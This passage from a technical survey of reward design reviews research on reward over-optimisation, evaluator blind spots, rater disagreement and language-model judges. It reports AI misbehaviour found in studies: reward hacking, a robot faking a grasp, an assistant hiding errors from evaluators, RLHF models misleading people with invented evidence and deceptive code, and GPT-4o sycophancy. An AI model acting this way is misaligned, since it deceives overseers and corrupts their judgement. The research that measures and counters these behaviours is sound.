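Some newer methods train a language model directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also describes these methods when quality is measured by GPT-4's preferences. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

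Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much additional comparisons help. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion, learned from up to 300,000 comparisons. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the designer allows, the gain in gold score is roughly proportional to

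$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

The reasoning treats each answer's quality as an independent draw from a normal distribution. The quality of the best of m such draws grows only as the square root of log m. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers and provide no information about the rest, so even perfect use of the data can at most identify the best of those 2M.

The formula implies steeply diminishing returns from collecting more comparisons. Ignoring constants, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the useful KL limit by 2.3 and the achievable gain by about 12%. Optimisation beyond that limit exploits the reward model's errors and adds little real quality. The formula fitted well for all three sizes of reward model, so increasing the model's size within that range did not change the pattern.

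This result assumes that someone chooses the pairs in advance, without knowing how good the answers are, so it does not cover fresh comparisons of the policy's new behavior, which prevented the endless volleys in Pong. That experiment is still good evidence for fresh comparisons, although its judge was simulated and its games were simple.

Formenti and colleagues try to make each new comparison more useful by searching for the reward model's errors. One language model writes an answer. A second sees that answer and writes an alternative intended to make several preference models disagree as much as possible about which is better. People could then label the pairs with the most disagreement. On new prompts, this method produced more pairs that the preference models got wrong. The experiments were small and used a synthetic judge, and the search can miss errors that all the preference models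 share.

Larger reward models and datasets allow more optimisation before quality falls, and fresh comparisons can correct an error in the reward model once the policy starts to exploit it. Neither approach eliminates over-optimisation, and fresh comparisons help only if people notice the fault, which they won't if the policy's behaviour misleads them.

### How reward models compare with reward code

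Hazra and colleagues claim that a reward model needs far more data than REvolve. Their yardstick is a collection of 650,000 clips for training a video classifier, but actual reward models for agents have needed much less:

| Method | Task | Human judgements | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model (Christiano and colleagues) | Backflip | About 900 pairs of 1–2 second clips | Under 1 hour |
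| Reward model (Christiano and colleagues) | An Atari game | 5,500 pairs of 1–2 second clips | About 5 hours |
| Reward model (Stiennon and colleagues) | Summaries | Tens of thousands of pairs | Thousands of hours |
| Reward code (ICPL) | Five robotics tasks, each separately | 11 selections from 30 videos | About half an hour |
| Reward code (REvolve) | Driving, running or opening a door | 1,400 pairs of 30–40 second clips | About 27 hours of viewing |

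The Atari reward models worked from screen images, so visual input alone does not require hundreds of thousands of labels. ICPL's experiments still support a weaker version of the claim. Most of ICPL's advantage over reward models came from GPT-4's prior knowledge, so a reward written as code probably needs fewer human judgements only when the language model's prior knowledge covers the task.

Reward code also takes more computation than a reward model. A reward model can learn alongside a single policy, while REvolve trains 112 policies from scratch. For driving, this takes about 5,600 GPU-hours on high-end chips.

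Reward code and learned reward models can both give feedback at every step. Reward code does so by design. Christiano's reward model does so even though people compare only whole clips, because the network has to divide each clip's score among its steps. Longer clips gave the network more information per comparison but less per second of video. The summary reward model scores only the finished summary, so the language model gets no direct signal about which words helped.

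A policy can over-optimise flawed reward code just as it can a flawed reward model. REvolve guards against this mainly by having people judge each policy after it has trained on its reward, so they can reject a policy that exploits a flaw in a way that shows on video. With a reward model trained on a fixed set of comparisons, people may not see the problem until training is over. This difference largely disappears when comparisons continue throughout training, as in the backflip experiment. The timing of the judgements may therefore matter more than whether the reward is code or a network.

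REvolve's human judgements also protect against reward errors only during the search, so anyone who later trains a new policy for longer on the winning reward program needs new judgements. A program with three or four terms probably has fewer strange errors than a reward model with millions of parameters, but REvolve's experiments can't confirm this because they include no reward model as a baseline.

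### Readable code and safety

Hazra and colleagues argue that REvolve suits safety-critical uses such as driving better than a reward model does, because its code is readable. They cite a 2023 news article about a way around ChatGPT's safeguards, which shows that a system trained with human feedback can fail, but not that engineers find faults more easily in reward code. The paper's own reward code for driving also weakens the claim, because the published version contains what looks like a sign error that favours the wrong speeds.

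Still, readable code is easier to check. An engineer can work out from that program which speeds earn the most, and can prove that the reward never exceeds 1. With a network, they can only test examples. Such tests can be informative. When Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in a summary, their largest reward model scored the correct version higher 97.2% of the time. Similar tests revealed its bias towards length. Knox and colleagues' comparison of a crash with a parked car would work on either kind of reward.

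But reading the reward often does not reveal how the agent will behave. OpenAI's hand-written backflip formula fits on one line, and nothing in it suggests that the flip will be inelegant. In REvolve, the policy that drives the car is a neural network that takes in camera images and six sensor readings and picks one of 66 combinations of steering and throttle. Even a perfectly clear reward program would not show what that network does when another car pulls out, so a safety case would still depend mostly on tests of the trained car.

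## Where human judgements depart from human intent

Comments, comparisons and reward models all start from a person's reaction to some behaviour, which is also a measurement with its own errors. People may be unable to see what matters, believe a persuasive wrong answer, disagree with each other, or choose on a different basis from the one the learning algorithm assumes. When a policy over-optimises a reward model, a person can often see that the result is bad and reject it, but this safeguard fails when the person's own judgement is at fault.

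### What evaluators cannot see

In the same project as the backflip, OpenAI used people's choices between video clips to train a simulated robot to grasp an object. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers report that they solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens in general when evaluators see only part of the situation. Let G be the true total reward of a sequence of states $\vec s$. The evaluator sees only the observations $O(\vec s)$, forms a belief B about what might have produced them, and judges the sequence by its expected reward under that belief:

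$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s) = \mathbb{E}_{\vec s\,' \sim B(\cdot \mid O(\vec s))}\big[G(\vec s\,')\big]$$

A standard reward model with unlimited comparisons learns $G_{\text{obs}}$, not G, so a policy trained on it maximises how good its behaviour looks.

In the main example, an assistant installs a graphics driver and then tries to install a second program that needs it. The evaluator sees only the log, and the assistant can run the second installation with error messages switched off. A visible failure is worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth −5 − r, where r is how much the evaluator dislikes concealment. A successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not error messages are switched off.

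If the log contains nothing after the driver, the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or simply stopped, which would be worth 0. With q for the probability that the evaluator gives to a hidden failure, the silent log looks worth −q(5 + r). Hiding errors therefore looks better than showing them whenever

$$q < \frac{5}{5 + r}$$

Suppose that r is 5 and the evaluator's suspicion q is 0.3. The evaluator then values a hidden failure, which leaves a silent log, at −3 and a visible failure at −5. Training therefore favours hiding failures, although a hidden failure is really worth −10. If q is 0.6 instead, the evaluator values the hidden failure at −6, which is worse than −5, so the assistant learns to show its errors.

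However, more suspicion does not always help. Suppose the second installation is so likely to fail that the assistant should stop after installing the driver. Stopping leaves a silent log, as hiding errors does, and a suspicious evaluator values a silent log at −6 but never values an attempt with visible errors below −5. The assistant therefore learns to make attempts that will probably fail, to show that it is not hiding errors. A trusting evaluator would lead it to hide failures instead, so no level of suspicion produces the right behaviour in this case.

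Lang and colleagues call the hiding *deceptive inflation* and the wasteful display *overjustification*. They proved that a policy that looks best to evaluators but is not truly optimal must do at least one of the two, compared with a truly optimal policy that looks worse to them. The proof assumes that evaluators always see the same thing in the same state.

One possible solution is to account for the evaluator's limited view in the learning algorithm. In four small tests based on this example and a similar one, the standard method never found the best policy, while a version that knew the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. The researchers attribute one of these three successes to luck, because the comparisons did not contain enough information to determine the right answer. The evaluator was also simulated, and the algorithm knew its beliefs exactly, which would be impossible with real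 people. Small errors in the assumed beliefs do little harm, but this has been proved only for cases where the comparisons contain enough information.

Where possible, it is simpler to give raters a better view. For example, a simulator can display contact force beside the video, which would have helped the raters who could not see whether Assistax's robot arm was touching the patient. When a full view is too expensive to provide every time, Lang and colleagues suggest mixing a few fully informed judgements with many cheaper ones.

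### When evaluators approve of wrong answers

People may lack the time or skill to check the relevant material, even when they have all of it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people could judge a language model's work before and after the model was trained on a proxy for their approval.

One model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had access to the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. A second model wrote Python programs, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each one. They could run the program and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from before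 or after training.

The question-answering model was trained with one of two reward models, one based on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. There were too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so the reward was whether a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This approximated the evaluators' own checks, which averaged 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward's correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, slightly below the 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

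Training hardly changed how often the models were correct, but it changed the evaluators' verdicts considerably:

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
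| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

The last column covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so the trained model's wrong answers were harder to recognise. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. A designer who looked only at approval would have concluded that all three models had improved.

The evaluators' comments help explain the change. The trained question-answering model selected or invented supporting evidence and built consistent arguments for false conclusions. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for, and passed the evaluators' own tests despite being wrong.

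The time limits probably contributed, but the task-specific reward model learned from people who had no time limit, so careful judgements in the training data did not prevent the problem. These were small models from 2024, and the programming reward only imitated human approval, so the error rates themselves may not carry over to current systems.

The mistakes are also hard to find afterwards, because evaluators in the study often approved wrong outputs with high confidence. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, raters scored robot videos and marked their confidence in each rating. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ratings differed from the benchmark score by an average of 0.19 at high confidence, 0.32 at medium and 0.27 at low. These estimates are too imprecise to establish an order, but they give no reason to think that reviewing only the low-confidence ratings would catch most errors.

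Wen and colleagues also tested an automatic tool that detects signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The tool had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did no better than chance on programs from the model trained for approval.

### The GPT-4o update

Users can also reward an answer for being pleasant. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it within days because the model had become *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

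That update made several changes at once, including adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because they can favour agreeable answers. A thumbs-down is still useful, since it usually means that something went wrong. OpenAI did not publish a test that isolates the effect of the ratings, so how much they contributed is uncertain.

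The checks before release relied partly on the same kind of approval. Automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the positive results. It later said that it would add sycophancy evaluations and treat sycophancy as a reason to block a release.

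### Help for evaluators

One way to help evaluators is to show them arguments for and against an answer. Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions from the same collection as Wen's. Two language models that could read the passage argued for opposite answers, and a person who couldn't read it chose between them. People chose correctly 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% with no help.

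More persuasive debaters also helped judges find the truth, the opposite of what happened in Wen's experiment. This is probably because an opponent can point out invented evidence, whereas Wen's evaluators heard only one side. The two studies do not test the same thing, because Khan's judges did not have the passage. Debate also suits questions with a right answer better than judgements such as whether a gait looks natural.

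### When people disagree

Some disagreement comes from people being inconsistent with themselves. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two raters' scores correlated at 0.83 on completion and 0.54 on naturalness. Both raters also scored some clips a second time without being told they were repeats, and their first and second scores correlated at 0.91 on completion and 0.71 on naturalness.

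If the raters are equally consistent, the estimated correlation between their underlying opinions on naturalness is 0.54 divided by 0.71, or about 0.76. The same calculation gives 0.91 for completion. Inconsistency would then account for about half of the gap between 0.54 and a perfect correlation on naturalness, and difference of opinion for the rest. The naturalness estimate is rough because it uses only 16 repeated clips and 17 shared ones. Collecting more ratings per clip would reduce the inconsistency but not the difference of opinion.

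*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what a reward model learns from people who want different things. It uses *hidden context* to mean anything that affects people's choices but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who made the choice. It proves that, given enough comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, a standard reward model ranks the options by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average.

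In a made-up example, half of the raters want a humanoid to be fast and half want it to be gentle. They compare four gaits:

| Gait | Value to those who want speed | Value to those who want gentleness | Average value | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0.50 |
| Careful walk | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0.50 |
| Jog | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Shuffle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |

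The reward model ranks the jog first because everyone prefers it to the shuffle, while the sprint and the walk each win only half of their comparisons. But the jog is worth only 2 to each group, whereas a coin toss between the sprint and the walk would be worth 5 on average to each. The jog wins only because the options include the shuffle, which nobody wants. Without it, the other three would tie.

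A comparison records which option a person prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. A reward model trained on the users' choices would penalize the chatbot for mentioning the grants, even though the students who need them would lose far more than the others gain.

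No algorithm can fully recover this information from comparisons alone. If half of the users prefer an answer and half prefer the alternative, the answer is good on average when the first half gain 3 from it and the rest lose 1, but bad on average when the first half gain 1 and the rest lose 3. The comparisons are the same in both cases. Pooling is usually harmless when people's valuations vary by about the same amount for every option, as they would with ordinary inconsistency, because the reward model's ranking then matches the ranking by average value.

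### Modelling disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each answer a range of possible scores, with a wider range where people's choices conflict. A designer can then look at the disputed answers, or train a policy to avoid them by scoring each answer near the bottom of its range.

They tested the method on comparisons of chatbot answers. Half of the labels reflected which answer was more helpful and half which was less harmful, and the reward model had no information about which standard applied. They then tested reward models on 187 pairs, each with a safe answer and a harmful answer to a prompt designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher in 25.1% of pairs. One version of the new method reduced this to 13.4% when it judged each answer by a score near the bottom of that answer's range. Its accuracy at picking the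 more helpful answer to ordinary prompts fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

The conflict in this test was partly artificial. In the original data, the kind of prompt revealed which standard applied, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half the dataset by the opposite standard. The improvement came from the cautious scoring, because the same model did worse than the ordinary one (32.1%) when they used its average score. Caution makes sense when one side of a disagreement concerns harm, but it would not help the humanoid, because the jog has the highest worst-case value and a cautious designer would choose it again.

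Another approach is to learn each person's preferences separately, from a few of their choices. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) propose in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that the model also use how long people take to choose, because a quick choice often means a strong preference. They report that response times helped their model adapt to new people, in both synthetic data and real decisions.

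The claim that adaptation is impossible without response times seems too strong. The proof covers a simplified one-layer network that can decode choices only linearly. If one person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, enough of them determine how much more that person values one answer than another, because stronger preferences produce more consistent choices. Response times may be most useful when there are few choices, or when people choose so consistently that their choices reveal little about the strength of their preferences. Response times still would not show how to weigh one person's interests against another's, and some people respond slowly only because they read slowly.

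Averaging raters' judgements may be the wrong response to disagreement when the designer has a particular goal. If the designer wants a gentle robot, ratings from people who want speed measure the wrong thing, even if they are accurate. Instructions to raters can help, as they apparently did for Christiano and colleagues' four-legged robot.

### What a choice between two clips means

Reward models trained on clips usually assume that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that *regret* describes people's choices better. The regret of a clip is how much worse the behaviour was than the best that the agent could have done from the same starting point. If nothing in the environment is random, it is

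$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big(\text{reward in the clip} + V^*(\text{end})\big)$$

where V* is the highest total reward available from a given state onwards.

Suppose a delivery robot is ten steps from its destination and every step costs 1. In one clip it takes two steps towards the destination, and in the other, two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will be indifferent. But almost anyone would prefer the first clip. It ends eight steps from the destination and the second ends twelve steps away, so their regrets are 0 and 4.

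Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues collected preferences from people in a simple delivery task. The regret model predicted those preferences better than the usual model did, and the rewards learned with it led to better behaviour. However, learning with the regret model takes much more computation, because it requires finding the best possible behaviour for each candidate reward during learning.

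In the delivery example, the mistaken assumption does little harm by itself. A reward model that fits these choices as if they reflected total reward might learn to give 0 for a step forward and −2 for a step back, and a robot trained on this would still go straight to its destination. But comparisons between clips of equal length cannot determine whether a constant should be added to the reward for every step. If the learned reward is 1.5 higher at every step, a step forward earns 1.5 and a step back earns −0.5. The robot can then earn a net reward of 1 for every two steps by going back and forth without ever arriving.

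Designers can also influence people to choose the way the algorithm assumes they do. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), by some of the same researchers, tested three ways: showing people the quantity that the model assumes they care about, training them to use it, and rewording the question. All three had significant effects. But they improve only the fit between choices and model, so even evaluators who follow the instructions perfectly would still miss faults they can't see.

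### Correcting a judgement and correcting a metric

Unlike a fixed metric, a person can reject a squat jump on first sight. People can also change what evaluators see, as OpenAI did by adding white lines. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes inspecting clips, finding that some camera angles hid the outcome of the task, and producing new videos. A designer can also rewrite a metric, but only after someone has looked at more than the score.

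These corrections have to continue as the agent changes. Otherwise, DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* warns, the agent may settle into strange behaviour like the endless volleys in Pong. But continued feedback does not help if every evaluator makes the same mistake. Wen's evaluators would probably have kept approving the wrong answers, because nothing in their task revealed the error. The researchers could measure the error only because they had reliable answers, from people who had read the passages without a time limit and from an average of 34 tests per program. A designer could check a small sample of approved behaviour much more thoroughly than the rest, and watch for approval that rises while the results of the thorough checks do not improve.

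Human judgements are easiest to check against human intent when careful work can settle whether an output is right, such as whether a robot hand is really holding an object or whether a program works. People can only give an opinion on whether a gait looks natural or a waterfall is beautiful, though a better view and more time can make that opinion more considered.

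## Models as judges in place of people

The time people spend watching policies limits a reward search. One REvolve run needed about 27 hours of human viewing, which cheaper computing would not reduce. Several systems therefore give most of the judging to a language model, or to a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. People judge few or none of the policies.

### How the Gran Turismo system divides the work

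Ma, Subramanian and colleagues built their system for the racing game Gran Turismo 7 and gave it the goal "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". They had no fitness function for this goal. Each run has four rounds:

1. GPT-4o writes ten reward programs. It works from a commented list of the game's variables, without the source code, and describes each reward component in words before writing it.
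2. A filter keeps the five programs that agree best with the judgements from earlier rounds.
3. Each of the five programs trains one racing agent for a fifth of the usual training time, which is about ten days.
4. GPT-4.1 compares all ten pairs of agents, and the Bradley–Terry model turns its choices into a ranking.
5. A person watches the top agent and comments on it. The next prompt contains this comment, the winner's reward code and the values of its components during training.

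An agent takes 10 to 30 minutes to finish a four-lap race. A person would need 3 to 10 hours to watch all 20 agents in a run, but needs 40 minutes to 2 hours to watch one winner per round. The time saved grows with the number of agents per round, because the person still watches only one.

GPT-4.1 receives only the first lap or the first three minutes of the race, whichever is shorter, at ten frames per second, along with the game's numerical data for each frame. The system cuts this into 15-second clips, and GPT-4.1 describes the two agents' clips side by side. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues found that this made the descriptions more accurate. A language model then reads all the descriptions and must name a winner, with no ties allowed. The comparison would not penalize an agent for forcing another car off the track after the first three minutes.

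### Filtering rewards before training

Training is the expensive step, so the filter tries to reject bad rewards in advance. It uses the *trajectory alignment coefficient*, which measures how well a reward function agrees with a set of past judgements:

$$\sigma(R, D) = \frac{2P - |D|}{|D|}$$

D is the set of past comparisons, and |D| is how many there are. P is the number of comparisons in which R gives the higher average reward per step to the run the judge preferred. The coefficient is 1 if the reward agrees with every judgement, −1 if it disagrees with all of them, and around 0 if it assigns values at random. A reward that agrees with 15 of 20 judgements scores (30 − 20)/20, or 0.5.

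The filter takes very little computation, because it only applies the reward code to recorded races. But it probably helped little in the Gran Turismo experiments. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues pooled the 400 judgements from ten runs and checked how many the filter would need to predict which of two rewards would produce the preferred agent. It needed about 100 to do comfortably better than guessing. Each round added ten judgements and the filter ran at the start of the round, so it had none in the first round and at most 30 in the last.

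More judgements might not be enough, because a reward can rank all the recorded races correctly and still favour behaviour that no recorded agent showed. In another of the paper's experiments, the researchers adjusted the weights of two poor rewards until, on recorded races, both correlated almost perfectly with the best reward the system had found. One of the adjusted rewards produced an agent that finished in better positions than before but collided with other cars more than the best reward would suggest.

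### Agreement with experts

To test the judge, ten people who knew the game compared pairs of agents from ten randomly chosen rounds. At least two people labelled each pair.

| Judge | Agreement with the experts |
|---|---|
| Another expert | 78.5% |
| GPT-4.1 with video and numerical data | 74.1% |
| GPT-4.1 with numerical data only | 71.5% |
| GPT-4.1 with video only | 63.0% |

The model judge agreed with the experts almost as often as they agreed with each other. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues treat the experts' agreement with each other as an upper limit, but a judge could exceed it because experts also make mistakes. If every pair has a right answer and everyone's errors are independent, two experts who agree 78.5% of the time are each right about 88% of the time, so a perfect judge would agree with them on about 88% of pairs. By the same calculation, GPT-4.1 was right about 82% of the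 time with all its inputs and 67% with video alone.

Most of the model's accuracy therefore came from the numbers. The experts had only the videos and still did better than GPT-4.1 did with both videos and numbers. This matters for tasks without a metric, because often nobody has quantified how the behaviour looks. A racing simulator can at least provide data on contact between cars and the position of every tyre.

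### What the human comments contributed

The researchers compared the full system with two others. One followed Text2Reward and used a single reward per round and a person's comments. The other kept the model judge and replaced the person's comments with a model's. They ran each system ten times and compared the results with GT Sophy, a champion-level agent with a reward that experts had refined over a long period.

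| System | Agents trained per round | Source of comments | Final agents within the conduct limits | Final agents that placed better than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 5 | A person | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Text2Reward's method | 1 | A person | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| No human feedback | 5 | A language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The gap between 10 and 8 could easily be luck, but a gap as large as the one between 10 and 3 would arise by chance only about 3 times in 1,000. The systems with 10 and 3 used the same judge to choose agents, so the difference between them must come from the comments. Choosing the best of five agents did not by itself keep the search within the rules.

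This does not rule out that a model could write useful comments, because the prompt for the replacement comments told the model to summarise the agent's behaviour objectively and not to say whether it was good or bad. The person, who was one of the researchers, presumably had no such restriction. A fairer test would have asked the model for criticism.

The final scores also depended on a metric, although the search did not use one. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues measured how long each agent was in contact with other cars and how long it was off the track. An agent that exceeded either limit was counted as finishing last. They set each limit at the highest value among five GT Sophy agents, and they acknowledge that this favours GT Sophy. They considered it necessary to measure time off the track because some agents had gained an advantage by taking illegal shortcuts.

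These are hand-picked proxies for sportsmanship, and time in contact does not distinguish an agent that rams another car from one that gets rammed. GT Sophy's own reward includes a complicated penalty intended to identify who was at fault. The 10 out of 10 result therefore means that the agents touched other cars and left the track no more than GT Sophy did. The researchers relied on people's opinion of the result for two further goals, driving the race in reverse and drifting as much as possible. One run was enough for each, although the researchers could not say how close the agents came to the best possible performance.

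### Scoring the steps of a task from images

The Gran Turismo judge picks a winner, but a person does most of the explaining. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) wanted the judge to do both. Their paper, *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, presents RDA, which keeps Eureka's loop of writing a reward, training on it and revising it, but selects rewards by how well the policy appears to follow the instruction.

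RDA first has GPT-5 split the instruction into subtasks and write rewards with components for them. After training, GPT-5 goes through images from several rollouts of each policy and gives every subtask 1 for success, 0.5 for partial success or 0 for failure, with a reason. If $s_{k,j}$ is the score for subtask j in rollout k, the reward with the highest average

$$\bar s = \frac{1}{KJ}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{J} s_{k,j}$$

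survives. The reasons guide the next version of the reward, and GPT-5 can also reword a subtask that turned out to be too vague.

In one task, a humanoid has to walk to a package, stand behind it, keep contact with it and push it to a target. A humanoid trained with Eureka's reward threw the package, which satisfied the success check. An early RDA policy also delivered the package, but it leaned its torso against it. GPT-5 scored the subtask of placing both hands on the package at 0.5 and reported weak hand contact. The revised reward multiplied the credit for moving the package by the amount of contact from whichever hand touched it less, so pushing with the torso alone no longer earned that credit.

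The researchers compared RDA with Eureka on 12 tabletop tasks for a robot arm and 4 humanoid tasks, giving both methods the same model and computing budget. *Alignment* is a rating, from 0 to 1, of how well videos of the policy match the instruction.

| Reward | Tabletop: alignment | Tabletop: success | Humanoid: alignment | Humanoid: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
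| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | Slightly above RDA |
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

On the humanoid tasks, the two systems succeeded about equally often, but RDA's policies followed the instructions more closely. Experiments on two tasks suggest that most of the gain in alignment came from analyzing images. Adding this analysis to a version of Eureka that reused earlier policies raised the alignment score from 0.35 to 0.82. Splitting the task into subtasks then added only 0.02 to the alignment score, but raised the success rate from 0.83 to 1.

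However, another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, gave the alignment ratings. RDA used one model to choose its rewards from images, and the researchers used another to score the results, so any mistake that the two models share would give RDA an advantage that Eureka did not have. The video of a humanoid throwing a package supports the main finding without any rating, but the size of the gap would be more convincing if people had rated the videos.

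RDA's judge also depends on the reward code it is supposed to assess. Its prompt includes the reward function and the value of each component over time. The model must describe the behaviour from the images, then use the reward values to classify success. These values help when something is hard to see in the images. In the package task, the judge cited a hand-contact value of 0.14 at one step as evidence of weak contact. But if the code measured contact wrongly, the same error would appear in both the reward and the evidence for its success. The apparent sign error in REvolve's driving reward shows that mistakes in reward code can survive a whole search.

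Besides the images, RDA also uses the benchmark's success condition. The code that GPT-5 receives includes this condition, and the prompt asks for a large reward when the agent meets it. The published reward for plugging in a charger calls the benchmark's success check directly. Lee and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that a model judge can supplement a metric that doesn't measure how a task is done, but weaker evidence for tasks with no success check.

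### When the language model writes the metric

LEARN-Opt takes a different approach and has the language model write a fitness function. Its creators, Cardenoso and Caarls, describe it in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*. A person supplies the task objective and a description of the system in words, including what each number in the agent's observations means. LEARN-Opt then trains policies on a first batch of rewards and builds its own evaluation:

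1. A planning model works out what good behaviour would look like and proposes a way to measure it.
2. A coding model turns the proposal into one function that computes the measurement from recorded data and another that ranks the candidates.
3. The system repeats this to make three such *analysers*. Each votes for its favourite candidate, and the majority decides.

The analysers stay the same for the rest of the search, so they take little compute to run. They use only numerical data, with no images.

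Cardenoso and Caarls tested LEARN-Opt on five tasks with GPT-4.1 nano, a small and inexpensive model. They ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka, which used hand-written metrics, ten times each per task. They also tested a version of LEARN-Opt with those metrics in place of its own. The table shows the average result for new policies trained on the winning rewards with new random seeds.

| Task and measure | Original reward | Eureka | LEARN-Opt | LEARN-Opt with hand-written metrics |
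|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole (error × 1,000, lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.02 | 5.59 | 6.88 |
| Quadcopter (distance from target, lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Ant (speed) | 7.04 | 5.55 | 5.30 | 7.01 |
| Humanoid (speed) | 5.79 | 3.99 | 4.46 | 4.53 |
| Cabinet (share of steps with the drawer open) | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

LEARN-Opt did better than Eureka on two tasks and worse on three, but most of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. None of the automated methods matched the original reward on average, although the best of ten runs often did. Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that a user should run the search several times. Picking the best run still requires a metric, and they used the hand-written metrics for this.

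Hand-written metrics improved LEARN-Opt's average on four of the five tasks, most clearly for the Ant and the quadcopter. The metrics it generated were therefore usable but somewhat worse than a person's, even on tasks where a suitable metric can be written in one line.

LEARN-Opt may not solve the problem of a metric that differs from human intent. Its objective for the humanoid is the same as Eureka's, to run forward as fast as possible. A model given this objective will most likely measure forward speed, so a squat jump would score as well as it did before. The planning model could add something about gait from its general knowledge, as GPT-4 sometimes did when it wrote rewards for Eureka, but the experiments scored the humanoid on speed alone and so could not show any benefit from this. Any mismatch would now be in a formula that the designer may never read, instead of one the designer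 wrote. Using three analysers reduces the risk that one of them picks an odd measurement, but all three could still take the objective too literally.

LEARN-Opt helps when a metric is merely tedious to write, or when the designer can't program. It helps much less with a task like making a beautiful waterfall, because its output still has to be a formula over recorded numbers. All five of its test tasks have obvious metrics. Cardenoso and Caarls chose the number of analysers by checking how often the vote picked the same candidate as a hand-written metric. That check would also be impossible for a task without a metric.

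One advantage they do not test is that the analysers are short programs. A designer could read three of them before the search continues, in far less time than it would take to watch 40 policies, and correct any that measure the wrong thing.

### Searches with and without the benchmark's signal

The systems above used different models, simulators and training budgets, so their results are hard to compare. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* ran several methods in one framework, BIRD, on 21 robotics tasks. Nearly every search trained 40 policies, and Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. *Supervised* methods, such as Eureka and the automated variant of REvolve, could choose candidates using the benchmark's own success signal or reward, while *unsupervised* methods had access to neither for this choice. RDA was the only published unsupervised method in the comparison, and its judge,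 also Claude Opus 5, received 20 images from each rollout.

REvolve did best on three of the four task groups, and RDA did best on the fourth, HumanoidBench. Otherwise no published method was consistently ahead. So a search without access to the benchmark's signal could compete with searches that had it.

RDA's results were more erratic on HumanoidBench and on Assistax, where a robot arm assists a patient. The researchers suspect that success on these tasks is hard to see in images. An image shows whether a button is down, but not how hard a sponge presses on a patient's skin. Twenty images from a 1,000-step episode can also miss brief events.

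RDA's lead on HumanoidBench may be due partly to how the competing supervised methods chose candidates. They used the benchmark's own reward, which a robot can earn by hopping backwards, but the final score was based on forward speed. RDA also starts each new policy from the best one so far, while the other published methods train from scratch. However, starting from the best policy did not clearly help in the paper's separate tests of design choices.

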